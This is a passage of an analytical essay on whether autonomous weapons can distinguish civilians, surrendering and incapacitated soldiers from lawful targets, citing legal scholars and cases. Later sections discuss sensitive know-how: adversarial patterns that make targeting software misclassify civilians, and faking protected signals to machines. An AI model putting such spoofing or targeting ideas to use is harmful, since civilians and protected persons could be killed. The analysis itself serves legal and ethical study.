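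Other recent weapons are designed to detect objects. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and aims a gun at them, according to Winter's JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Manson's book describes an American project for a drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. These tasks are closer to those of older missile defences, though a fishing boat can still resemble a military one.

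None of these accounts includes a false-positive rate. As with soldiers, calculating one requires knowing how many protected people the drones left alone. Recorded video could in principle supply that number if somebody found out who the people in it were, and researchers would then have better data than they have for soldiers. But an army that released the video would show its enemy how the weapon recognises targets.

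### Who is most likely to be misidentified?

Errors may also affect some people much more than others. In a 2023 submission to UN talks, the State of Palestine warned that a system might associate all men of military age with combatants. Software could learn this association if most of the fighters in its training data were young men. It would then perform well when tested on similar data, but would put a young farmer in far more danger than his sister doing the same work.

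Winter raises the same concern about gender and warns of a similar risk with race. He concludes that people should supervise autonomous weapons throughout their operation and be able to intervene. But supervisors can correct a bias only if they look for different evidence. In the reported checks on Lavender's targets, an officer who confirmed that a target was male and then approved him was relying on the same association that Palestine had warned about.

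Human Rights Watch includes people with disabilities among those whom biased software may disproportionately harm. This could happen when a weapon relies on shapes and movements to identify targets. A crutch is about as long as a rifle, and a man leaning on one may hold it at a similar angle. Someone with an unusual gait may match a profile for a person carrying a heavy load. A deaf woman who keeps walking after a warning may appear to be ignoring it, and a person with a tremor may appear to be reaching for something.

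Soldiers can make all of these mistakes too, but a soldier may know what a crutch is for and can sometimes look again or ask a companion. Software may have been trained on data that includes few or no disabled people.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 20 of the 950 protected people in the earlier example use crutches, and that the software mistakes 20% of them for armed fighters but only 0.6% of everyone else. It would misidentify four people with crutches and five or six others. Its overall false-positive rate would still be about 1%, even though a crutch user would be more than 30 times as likely as anyone else to be misidentified.

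A random test might not reveal the problem. A sample of 300 people from this population would include about six with crutches, and there would be a 26% chance that the software got all six right (0.8<sup>6</sup>). To show that the error rate for crutch users was below 1%, testers would need 300 error-free trials with crutch users alone. They would need another 300 for wheelchair users, and for each other group whose equipment or movements the software might mistake for a threat.

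## Must a machine understand intentions to tell fighters from civilians?

More training data might teach software to tell a crutch from a rifle. Many critics of autonomous weapons think the harder problem would remain, because knowing that a man has a rifle doesn't establish whether anyone may shoot him. Their argument has three premises:

1. Where fighters wear no uniform, an attacker has to judge people by what they are doing and why.
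2. Judging this takes an understanding of other people's minds and of the situation they are in.
3. Machines lack that understanding.

The critics conclude that machines cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians in such wars. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes a similar argument and calls the assessment of intentions "key to distinguishing targets". To show that soldiers would do better, the argument needs a fourth premise, that soldiers understand intentions and can use that understanding in combat. Trabucco and Heller complain that critics usually leave this premise unstated.

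### What do machines lack?

Human Rights Watch relies on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that when attackers can't assume that everyone present is a combatant, identifying the combatants "frequently requires the attribution of intention". In a passage Heller quotes, they add that a robot unable to tell fear from anger will have a very hard time assessing intent. A man running towards a checkpoint may be about to attack it or may be fleeing something behind him.

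Human Rights Watch goes further and claims that only a soldier who has emotions can understand another person's emotional state. It cites Guarini and Bello's remark that a system without emotion could not predict what others will feel or do "based on its own states". That is true, but it rules out only predicting others by imagining oneself in their place. People also learn from experience how others behave. A shepherd can tell when a dog is about to bite without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A machine might similarly learn which movements usually come before an attack without having feelings itself. It would still fail when people departed from the usual pattern, as they often do in a war.

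Trabucco and Heller describe Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, as probably the roboticist whom others cite most on this question. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, lists three things that robots lack:

- **Adequate sensing.** Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors may show that something is a human, but not much else. British teenagers, he notes, defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.
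- **A definition of "civilian" that programmers could turn into code.** The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.
- **Battlefield awareness and common-sense reasoning.** A robot that could see the difference between a uniform and a shirt would still need these.

Sharkey (2012) argues in *Killing Made Easy* that when fighters wear no uniforms, an attacker needs a "theory of mind", the ability to understand someone's intentions and predict what they will probably do. He accepts that robots might gain some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspects that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing would be enough.

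His first point, as he put it, is out of date. Within a few years, Project Maven's software could pick out vehicles and people in drone video, though with many errors. The second is weaker than it looks. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so instead of defining a civilian, designers can define a few kinds of lawful target narrowly and have the weapon leave everyone else alone. Modern software also learns from labelled examples, without a written definition. But somebody still has to decide what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities and apply that decision to thousands of pictures, such as those of men with spades. If two lawyers would label a picture differently, the software will learn the view of the one who labelled it. The third point, the lack of common sense, is the most serious, and most of the dispute since then has been about how often an attacker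 needs common sense.

### The ICRC's argument from context

In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that deciding whether a person is protected involves contextual judgements about status, conduct, intent and causality, and that engineers cannot reduce these to formulae or numbers for a target profile. In one of its examples, whether a person who steals weapons from a base keeps his protection depends on why he steals them.

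The ICRC also argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful. This is feasible only if the target's legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike. An enemy warship will almost certainly still be a military objective an hour later, but a man carrying mortar shells may have put them down and gone home. Because people can move and behave in countless ways, the ICRC finds it "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile using these weapons against humans with the requirement to judge each strike in advance.

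The claim about formulae is partly a prediction, and machines could prove it wrong. If software sorted the two kinds of thief correctly, it would hardly matter that nobody could write down how, since soldiers can't write down how they recognise a threat either. The argument about timing is mainly legal. A more capable machine would not fully answer it, because the ICRC holds that a person must make the legal judgement, though Sari disputes that reading of the law. The two arguments are still connected, because if a weapon reliably attacked only people who were firing at troops, its user would know much more when activating it about whether its strikes would be lawful.

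### Does the law depend on what people intend?

Defenders of autonomous weapons mostly reject the second premise. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Heller quotes, writes that a human fighter never knows another person's intent and has no duty to inquire into it, but responds to "objective indications of the danger a person represents". Heller argues that soldiers in uniform are lawful targets whatever they are thinking, and that a civilian's motives don't matter either if he fires at the enemy or marks targets, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities.

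The criterion of belligerent nexus requires that somebody designed the act to help one side and harm the other. Heller points out that the ICRC's own guidance judges this by the act's "objective purpose", which does not depend on the state of mind of each person involved. A villager who helps to fire a mortar only because his cousin shamed him into it still takes part in hostilities.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that attackers must read minds, but an objective fact may still be impossible to observe. Whether a bank transfer is a gift or a loan repayment is objective, yet nobody can tell from the transfer alone. Similarly, the two weapons thefts differ in where the weapons are going, which is a fact about a plan and not a private feeling, but a camera above the base would not show it. Recognising an act's objective purpose therefore often takes context, so a weaker version of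 the second premise survives, which is that an attacker may need to know what the act is part of, though not what the person feels.

Intentions and knowledge also matter in some cases. According to the guidance, a person's state of mind "generally" doesn't affect belligerent nexus, but Melzer makes an exception for civilians who are totally unaware of the part they are playing, such as a driver who doesn't know his vehicle contains a bomb. He also excludes self-defence against unlawful violence. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers because they are looting his shop and attacking his family keeps his protection, even though his gunfire looks the same as a fighter's.

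The defenders concede part of this. Sassòli acknowledges, in a passage that Trabucco and Heller quote, that it may be particularly difficult to automate recognition of the signs that convince a person that someone is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Heller accepts that compliance with the principle of distinction will sometimes depend on a human ability to discern intent. He wrote in 2023 that giving a machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, software with roughly human ability across most tasks, which he thought was decades away. So he largely accepts the third premise, and his optimism depends on the law rarely requiring common sense. He says that intent is irrelevant in most combat situations but doesn't try to count them. He is probably right about wars between uniformed armies, but when fighters wear ordinary clothes, intent may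 matter in a large share of attackers' decisions.

### Do soldiers understand any better?

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, observes that fighters have posed as civilians for decades, even centuries, to avoid attack by human-controlled weapons. They probably wouldn't have kept doing so if soldiers could reliably recognize the disguise.

Soldiers can also draw the wrong conclusion from plenty of context. The American troops in Afghanistan who shot the women cutting grass with sickles knew that the enemy had attacked in that area before, and inferred that the group was hostile. They also mistook the women for men because they saw no headscarves. According to Trabucco and Heller, the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The same article cites an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine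 would not have this bias, but its designers could program it to expect trouble wherever there had been trouble before, and it would still have had to distinguish a sickle from a rifle.

The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for a frightened patrol that has just arrived. It is more plausible for soldiers who have spent months in a valley, know who grazes sheep there and can send an interpreter to ask questions. A drone that arrives with a target profile lacks this local information unless somebody has supplied it.

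### Four cases

Critics argue that an attacker who sees a man in ordinary clothes crossing a field with a rifle must understand why he is armed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that in some wars civilians have to carry the same weapons as fighters, so soldiers and machines alike should often hold fire until someone acts violently. The software would then need to establish only whether the man is armed and how he is using the weapon, for example whether he is aiming it at friendly troops.

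Under this rule, the weapon would spare most farmers, but also a fighter walking to an ambush. On the ICRC's reading, he may already be a lawful target because of his lasting combat role in an armed group, but the drone's camera can't show that role. Once the man shoots, sensors can detect the flash and the direction of fire, though not always what he is shooting at, which may be a wolf or a looter. Wood thinks that targeting people on such evidence is unlikely to hit anyone protected. That seems right for a man in a long exchange of fire with a patrol, but less so for one who has fired a single shot, and a machine could often wait to see whether he fires again.

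Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could identify with her fear and recognise the game, whereas a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller replies that if the guns are recognisably toys, the machine needs only object recognition. Sassòli adds that a soldier who could see they were toys could not lawfully fire even if the children hated him and wanted to kill him. If the toys look real, the mother's words may reveal that they are not, and translation software could help a machine understand her where a foreign soldier would not. Heller concedes that if she shouts nothing as clear as "toy", a soldier would be better at recognising play. But he thinks a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a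 friend die would very likely make a mistake.

The children's status depends on the fact that their guns can't fire. As evidence that a machine could establish this, Heller cites a security scanner that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Trabucco and Heller describe it as checking people who pass through a doorway or turnstile. Detecting real guns there does not show that it would reject good replicas in a street. A machine could avoid the problem without understanding play by holding its fire until somebody shot at it, which a child with a toy gun will never do. But if the machine were guarding soldiers, waiting would put them at risk too.

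Sharkey mentions "insurgents burying their dead" as a situation in which lethal force is inappropriate, but doesn't explain the case further. Legally, members of an armed group who have a continuous combat function remain lawful targets at a funeral, subject to the rule against excessive harm to civilians. Their relatives and neighbours are protected, even if they bring rifles and fire a salute.

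A camera could detect a coffin and a procession, which might keep a drone from treating the salute as an attack. It could not show which mourners belong to the group, so an attacker would need intelligence from another source. Sharkey may also mean that nobody should attack people who are burying their dead, even if the law allows it. Arkin's governor could enforce that with a rule against attacks in cemeteries, without understanding grief, but the rule would not protect a family burying someone in a field not mapped as a cemetery.

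Heller counts a civilian's delivery of ammunition to soldiers on the front line as direct participation in hostilities, whatever the civilian intends. Wood lists carrying supplies to combat units among the acts that can be hard to detect. Both can be right, because an act can meet the legal test Heller describes and still be hard to detect.

The relevant facts are what the lorry contains, where it is going and, in exceptional cases, whether the driver knows. Under Melzer's guidance, driving ammunition to an active firing position is direct participation, but driving it from a factory to a port is too remote from the fighting. A drone could follow the lorry and record soldiers unloading shells, but until then a covered lorry full of shells looks much like one full of flour. The attacker might not need to settle the driver's status, because a lorry supplying the enemy with ammunition is itself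 a military objective, but the attacker still has to know what the lorry is carrying. If the driver is a protected civilian, his expected death counts in the proportionality test.

### Do vision-language models supply the missing context?

Much of this debate concerns software that sorts objects into fixed classes. Heller cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, as evidence that machines can recognise uniforms. Vision-language models work differently. Developers train them on large numbers of images paired with text, and a user can then ask about a picture in ordinary words. The model turns the picture into the same kind of numbers it uses for words, and generates an answer piece by piece. Given a picture of a coffin, bowed heads and rifles, it can suggest that the scene is a funeral, although nobody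 has written a rule for recognising one.

The blanket claim that machines lack context is therefore no longer convincing. But such a model may still lack the particular context that decides someone's status. Even a perfect description of the funeral will not reveal who fought last week. Software could combine the picture with intelligence reports, but a false report would then affect how it interprets an innocent scene, much as the earlier attacks affected how the soldiers saw the women with sickles.

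These models also learn what a scene usually means, but the people most at risk may be doing something unusual. If groups without headscarves are usually men, a model might mistake women without headscarves for men. A model's answer could also depend on how a question is worded, such as whether it is asked if a man is burying a bomb or what he is doing.

Even a high score on a test of scene understanding would not show that a model was safe to use in a weapon. In the earlier example of 50 lawful targets among 1,000 people, if a model correctly judged 90% of people with hostile purposes and 90% of people with harmless ones, about two thirds of those it called hostile would be protected.

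A more relevant test would use pairs of scenes that look alike but differ in purpose, such as a man repairing a drain beside a road and a man burying a mine in the same place. Testers would film them from a drone at realistic distances. They could hire actors so that they knew the true purpose of each act, although an actor pretending to bury a mine may move differently from someone handling a real one. They could then give the model background information, some of it false. If true information did not improve the model's answers, the model would not be using context. If one false report made it label most of the repairmen as mine-layers, it would be too easily misled to be used for choosing targets.

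### What could run on a small weapon?

A large model that does well in a data centre may be no use on a small drone, which has to carry its own computer and battery. Suppose a large model has 200 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and a small one has 4 billion. At half a byte per parameter, the large model needs 100 gigabytes of memory and the small one needs two. A drone with eight gigabytes of memory could hold only the small one.

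Speed is also a problem. To generate each token, which is a word or part of a word, a model of conventional design has to read all its parameters from memory. If the drone's computer can read 100 gigabytes a second, the small model could produce at most 50 tokens a second, and the large one only one, even if it fitted. A 20-token answer would take the small model 0.4 seconds and the large one 20 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel eight metres while the small model answered and 400 metres while the large one did. These figures are only illustrative and leave out the time to process the picture.

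Engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which narrows the gap between them. But the small model might nearly match the large one's average score and still do much worse on rare scenes. Testers would have to run the version the weapon will carry, on the weapon's own computer, to learn how well the weapon can identify targets.

A model that judges intentions poorly would be safer for stopping attacks than for starting them. Designers could have simpler software look for an obvious hostile act, such as firing at troops, and let the model stop the attack if it found a likely innocent explanation. The model could then only reduce the number of people attacked, though some of those it spared would be lawful targets. The benefit would disappear if designers relied on the model to catch mistakes and let the simpler software flag people on weaker evidence.

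The drone could also send its video by radio to a large model elsewhere, which might answer faster or watch more drones at once than people could. But a link that can carry video to a data centre can usually carry it to a human operator too, and an enemy who jams it cuts off both. The large model would therefore be unavailable when the drone has lost contact with its operator, which is when an army has the most reason to want an autonomous weapon.

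## Could a machine recognise surrender and incapacity?

An army could avoid most of these difficulties by sending autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, such as a stretch of front line whose residents have left. The weapons would still have to tell protected people from lawful targets, because any soldier there can become protected within seconds by surrendering or losing consciousness from a wound. A drone may correctly identify an enemy rifleman, begin its dive and reach him just after he has dropped his rifle and put up his hands.

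The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), grants that machines will be able to tell military from civilian objects in at least some settings. He suggests they could find enemy troops simply by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet would still match that description.

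### Is surrender an intention or a gesture?

Sparrow gives two reasons why surrender is hard for machines to recognise. A machine must perceive what people are doing, such as leaving cover and letting go of a weapon, as well as what they are. The signs of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Because the two sides may not share conventions, Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is "fundamentally a question of recognizing an intention".

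In Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders has three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent. He thinks people read such intentions well because their ancestors' survival depended on it. He expected machines to struggle with the task for perhaps several decades, but he saw no reason why they could never do it.

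Heller and Wood reply that Article 41 protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so an attacker only has to recognise the expression. Heller points out that a soldier who has secretly decided to give up but still holds his rifle remains a lawful target, while one who puts down his rifle and raises his hands is protected even if his enemies suspect he will fight again. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes the usual signs on land as laying down weapons and raising the hands, or ceasing fire, waving a white flag and coming out of shelter with hands up. Heller regards identifying these signs as object recognition, much like identifying a uniform. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the recognised gestures involve giving up the means to fight. A weapon could therefore check for empty hands as well as for the gesture.

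The commentary, however, qualifies its mention of raised hands with "in general", and Article 41 lists no gestures. A soldier who surrenders in an unusual but clear way is equally protected, but a weapon that recognises only the usual signs will not detect his surrender. So an attacker may still need context to interpret a gesture, as Sparrow says.

The conventions for surrendering can be uncertain. Sparrow says aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in the air, whereas according to the ICRC's commentary, waggling the wings is generally accepted. Wood notes that pilots now often fight beyond visual range, where they would have to surrender by radio.

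### Running men, missing arms and divided groups

Suppose a soldier runs towards the enemy with his hands up because his own side is shooting at him for deserting. He is surrendering. If he ran the other way with his hands up, he might be trying to escape, in which case he would lose his protection. The two cases could look identical in a single picture, so the software would have to follow him from frame to frame and know where each side's positions are. A human soldier might fear that the running man was carrying explosives, but an expendable machine could let him come closer.

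A surrender rule that requires two raised hands would not protect a soldier who has lost or broken an arm. If designers relaxed it to one raised hand, it would also cover a man about to throw a grenade. A trained model might do better by combining several clues, such as an open palm, the absence of a weapon and a slow walk. Training it would require examples of injured people surrendering, which testers could film with actors, including some who have lost limbs.

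Surrender is harder to handle when only part of a group gives up. If two of five soldiers in a trench stand up with their hands raised while the other three keep shooting, only the two are protected. A weapon that fires single shots could attack the other three, provided its tracking software did not confuse them with the two. A drone that drops grenades could not attack the three without endangering the two. It is unclear whether the law would forbid dropping a grenade, because the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I refers to harm to civilians. Software that spared the whole trench as soon as anyone surrendered would avoid killing the two, but it would let the three keep shooting.

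Designers can at least choose which mistakes to risk. Suppose a drone meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. It recognises 19 of the 20 and wrongly takes 2% of the other 980 to be surrendering. It would attack one person who had surrendered and spare about 20 who were still fighting. Sparing those fighters may be acceptable if the drone is cheap and no friendly troops depend on it, at least until the enemy learns to feign surrender.

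### Can anyone surrender to a machine?

Soldiers have already surrendered to machines, although people were watching through the cameras. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded through gestures with the crew of a Ukrainian drone, who dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its remotely operated drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry present.

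In these cases a camera supplied enough detail for a person to recognise surrender, but the cases don't show that software could have done so. The crew near Bakhmut also had to decide what to do with a man they could not seize. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* treats the attempt to surrender, its processing and its completion as separate elements. An autonomous drone might recognise the attempt but be unable to do anything more.

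According to Sparrow, soldiers could surrender to a drone that has no way to capture them and wait for it to leave. If nobody came to take them prisoner within a reasonable time, they would be entitled to rejoin the fight. The drone's owners might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Sparrow credits the ethicist Stephen Coleman with the suggestion that nobody can surrender unless the other side has a unit able to take control of them. A drone would then have no surrenders to recognise. Sparrow replies that using such a drone would arguably be unethical in a wide range of roles. The suggestion also fits poorly with Article 41, which has separate protections for people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people already in the enemy's power. A better answer is for the drone to hold its fire and call soldiers to collect the prisoners, but this requires a radio link,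 which the enemy may jam.

Sparrow also considers electronic beacons that signal surrender. He thinks they are plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantryman, let alone every insurgent. Machines would still have to recognise other signals unless beacons were the only way to surrender to them, which would be disastrous for anyone whose beacon was lost or broken.

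*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that manufacturers put radio tags in all portable weapons and that autonomous weapons spare anyone without a tag. Every state would have to cooperate and modify its existing rifles. Even then, an autonomous weapon would have to locate a tag very precisely to distinguish a soldier holding his rifle from one who had just thrown it down beside him.

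### Soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men were shirtless, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. According to the Israeli army's inquiry, a soldier judged them a threat and opened fire, and two died. The third fled into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the troops to hold their fire, but when the man came out, soldiers who had not heard the order shot him. The army said the shooting broke its rules of engagement.

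The hostages were civilians, so they were protected whatever they signalled. The soldiers mistook them for enemy fighters, but enemy fighters who behaved the same way would also have been protected. The white cloth was one of the most conventional signs of surrender. A weapon that held its fire whenever it detected a white flag and no weapons might have spared all three men. This supports Heller's case for machines more directly than most of the laboratory evidence about frightened soldiers does.

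One incident doesn't show how often soldiers make this mistake, and armies have little reason to record how many surrendering people they shoot.

Sparrow considers whether machines should have to recognise surrender as well as actual soldiers do, as well as conscientious soldiers would, or almost perfectly. The argument for the strictest standard is that surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked at all, and that nothing obvious limits how well machines could eventually perform. He leaves the choice open.

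### Has anyone tested automatic recognition?

There appears to be no published test of software that recognises surrender, so nobody can say whether machines do it as well as soldiers. Wood cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns can issue warnings, demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. He presents this as evidence that machines can already recognise surrender, but the claims don't include error rates.

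The research papers mostly describe what might be possible. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) includes basic signs of surrender among recognition problems that range "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". But its worked example is software that finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. A red cross has a fixed shape, while a surrendering soldier may be half hidden in a trench, facing away or holding a dirty vest instead of a flag.

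Hinck and colleagues propose collecting drone footage from the internet and from armies' own files, labelling the people in it, and training a model to recognise protected people from their posture, but they report no results. Footage that armies publish would be a poor sample, because armies choose which surrenders and attacks to show.

### Surrender after launch

Even a weapon that could recognise surrender perfectly might strike somebody who surrendered too late for it to turn away. Sparrow compares this with a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes before it hits a ship. If the ship surrenders in the meantime, he considers the deaths a tragedy and not a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrender. He says that a weapon used in this way is on a "tight leash", because there is little time between launch and impact and the few targets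 are already under observation, so the person who launches it can check for surrender.

The comparison is less convincing for a small drone. Suppose a pilot selects a soldier 400 metres away, jamming cuts the radio link, and software flies the drone the rest of the way at 20 metres a second. The soldier has 20 seconds to surrender. Unlike a torpedo, the drone has a camera pointed at him the whole time, so its designers could try to make it veer away if he puts up his hands. If they don't, the pilot may be blameless, but the army has chosen to ignore information that its weapon collects.

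Sparrow is more troubled by weapons on a "long leash", which may search for targets for months after launch. No person checks whether a particular soldier has surrendered before the weapon kills him, and calculating beforehand that few surrendering soldiers will die may not fulfil the attacker's duty to him. These weapons may also conflict with the ban on denying quarter. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, explains that the law prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Someone could launch a weapon that can't recognise surrender without wanting everyone dead, so whether this breaks the ban depends on whether attackers must preserve the chance to surrender or merely not deny it on purpose. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about such weapons.

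### Recognising people who are incapacitated

An unconscious soldier gives no signal, so Heller's reply about outward expression doesn't help. Looking for injuries isn't enough either, because a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. From above, an unconscious soldier may look the same as one who is asleep or lying in ambush. The law allows an attacker to kill a soldier who is asleep or in ambush, but not one who is unconscious.

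Wood argues that an attacker's duty depends on what the attacker can perceive. Infantrymen clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they shoot, so they must spare some wounded enemies whom a pilot overhead could not be expected to notice. He applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting largely determine what they can recognise. Very limited systems could therefore be lawful for some missions.

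This could reward armies for using weapons that perceive little. The user of a drone that registers only a warm shape would have less to answer for after killing a helpless man than the user of one whose camera could show his missing leg. Wood says that a weapon's limitations are not an excuse, because they restrict where an army may use it. He also accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy would break the rule against leaving no survivors. In his view, autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or armies must use them in ways that protect such people by default, such as in single strikes that cannot be followed by an attack on the wounded.

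This answers part of the objection. However, the duty in Article 57 to choose weapons that reduce incidental harm refers to civilians, so it gives an army little reason to buy the better camera for a battlefield with no civilians. Article 41 is more useful because it protects people whom an attacker "should" recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A court could count the army's choice of a poor sensor among those circumstances. A pilot usually has other reasons for flying high, but an army would find it harder to explain why it left an affordable camera off its drone.

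A small drone's camera often shows more than a pilot can see. Hinck and colleagues mention a case in Ukraine in which a drone under human control dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier. If the operator could see the injury, Wood's account should give the operator nearly the same duty as an infantryman. An autonomous drone with the same camera would record the same evidence, but its software might not recognise the injury. If the duty depended on what the software can recognise, an army could reduce its obligations by installing worse software.

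The closest published measurement comes from a system designed to help medics. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) combined drone video with readings from body-worn sensors and reported 85.7% accuracy in classifying six actions. Four represented injuries: a hurt arm, a hurt head, limping, and walking then collapsing. The other two, crawling and running, represented uninjured soldiers. Healthy cadets acted out all six, and for three of the injuries the researchers used a model trained on hospital patients' records to make the cadets' vital signs resemble those of injured people.

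That is about one error in seven, under easier conditions than an attacker would face. Enemy soldiers will not wear the attacker's sensors, and Ahmad and colleagues call visual evidence alone "brittle" when the drone's view is cluttered, blurred or obstructed. A wounded man may also crawl, which this system would count as a sign that he was uninjured. The six actions don't include lying still, so the test doesn't cover cases where the drone arrives after a soldier has collapsed.

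Designers could restrict the weapon to attacking soldiers who are firing, so that it wouldn't have to judge whether anyone was incapacitated. It would then spare anyone who was unconscious, asleep or hiding. Sparrow objects that this would remove much of the weapon's military value, because enemy troops would learn to stop shooting whenever it came near. He concedes, though, that a weapon able to stop enemy fire just by circling overhead would still be useful.

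## What happens when people hide or fake their status?

Once soldiers know what a weapon spares, they can change their behaviour accordingly. Sparrow considers it entirely ethical to stop firing to escape a drone that attacks only people who are firing. But fighters may also respond unethically, by pretending to be civilians, pretending to surrender, or painting a red cross on a lorry full of weapons. An enemy may also make civilians look like fighters so that the weapon attacks those civilians.

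### Which of these tricks are perfidy?

Perfidy means pretending to have protected status in order to betray the enemy's trust and attack. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. It allows ordinary deception, such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages, because these don't lead the enemy to think that the law protects someone.

A fighter who wears a farmer's clothes to slip past a patrol may forfeit the right to be treated as a prisoner of war, but he has not yet committed perfidy. He commits it if he uses the disguise to approach the patrol and shoot a soldier.

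A man who raises his hands to draw soldiers out of cover and then throws a grenade at them also commits perfidy. Kwik (2024) notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that misusing the red cross is unlawful even if it hurts nobody, and that inflicting harm by misusing it is a war crime.

Making civilians look like targets isn't perfidy, because it invites an attack instead of protection. Kwik, a researcher in international law, gives a fictional example in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army occupies a town and guards it with automated sentry guns. Its enemy distributes toy turtles at the market, and a pattern on their shells makes the guns' software classify them as rifles. The guns shoot dozens of people on their way home. Kwik argues that the enemy has used the occupier's guns to attack those civilians, in breach of Article 51.

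The answer is less clear when civilian deaths are only a by-product. Suppose the enemy uses a pattern to make a tank waste its shells on imaginary targets in a town. Kwik would call this an attack if the enemy could foresee that the shells would hurt someone. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* treats this as more doubtful, because merely deflecting a weapon may not count as an act of violence. Either way, Kwik says the weapon's owner must keep taking precautions and checking that the system is reliable.

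Lawyers also disagree about whether deceiving only a machine can be perfidy, since Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence and belief. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the adversary must be human, because a machine just executes its program. He took the opposite position with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They argue that a false signal is enough if it makes the other side hold its fire as the law requires.

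Their main reason is what they call a "compliance paradox". The more reliably an army's weapons spare protected people, the more the army exposes itself to enemies who fake protected status. If faking it were lawful, armies would have a reason to make their weapons less careful. This argument is persuasive because a wounded soldier depends on the red cross whether a person or a camera is looking at it. But intent may be hard to establish. Kwik pointed out in 2024 that a pattern might make an enemy tank's software classify soldiers as Red Cross staff, while the soldiers' own side knows only that the tank doesn't shoot at them.

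### Can a machine tell a real surrender from a false one?

Sparrow argues that a machine must be able to distinguish real intentions from feigned ones, which is much harder than recognising a signal. A weapon could probably detect that a unit it had just spared had opened fire, but it would be harder to decide what to do if the same unit then put up its hands again. Sparrow says that attacking the unit at that point would require confidence that both surrenders were tricks. If the weapon always spared the unit, its members could surrender whenever the weapon came near and resume fighting once it had left. They might escape punishment by destroying the weapon before it transmitted its video.

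Heller agrees that the task is hard, but thinks the relevant question is whether people do it any better. He relies partly on Schmitt's point that fighters have long posed as civilians. This history shows that the trick often works on people, but not that it works on them as often as it would on a machine, because a desperate fighter might try something that succeeds one time in five.

Heller also points out that soldiers have to infer a false surrender from behaviour, such as a man reaching for the rifle he has just put down. He thinks software could recognise that movement as well as a soldier, and a machine with no life to protect could wait for it. The law also requires waiting, since a man who has clearly surrendered stays protected until his actions show that he is still fighting.

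However, a machine that holds its fire can put other people in danger. Somebody has to collect the prisoners, and a man with a hidden grenade can wait until that person arrives. A man with an automatic rifle that fires 600 rounds a minute can fire ten shots in the one second a machine might take to confirm that he is shooting. Someone wearing a bomb may give no warning, and if he sets it off in a checkpoint queue, it will also kill the people around him.

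White and his co-authors imagine a convoy that transmits humanitarian codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches an entry in a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system classifies it as medical, so the defenders' weapons hold their fire. Minutes later, the convoy's unmanned vehicles launch armed drones that kill or injure some of the defenders. Holding fire put the defenders at risk even though their weapons were expendable.

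An army can reduce this danger by sending the machine well ahead of its soldiers, or by making people approach one at a time. Neither helps much if the machine is already guarding a crowd.

### How can a pattern mislead software but not people?

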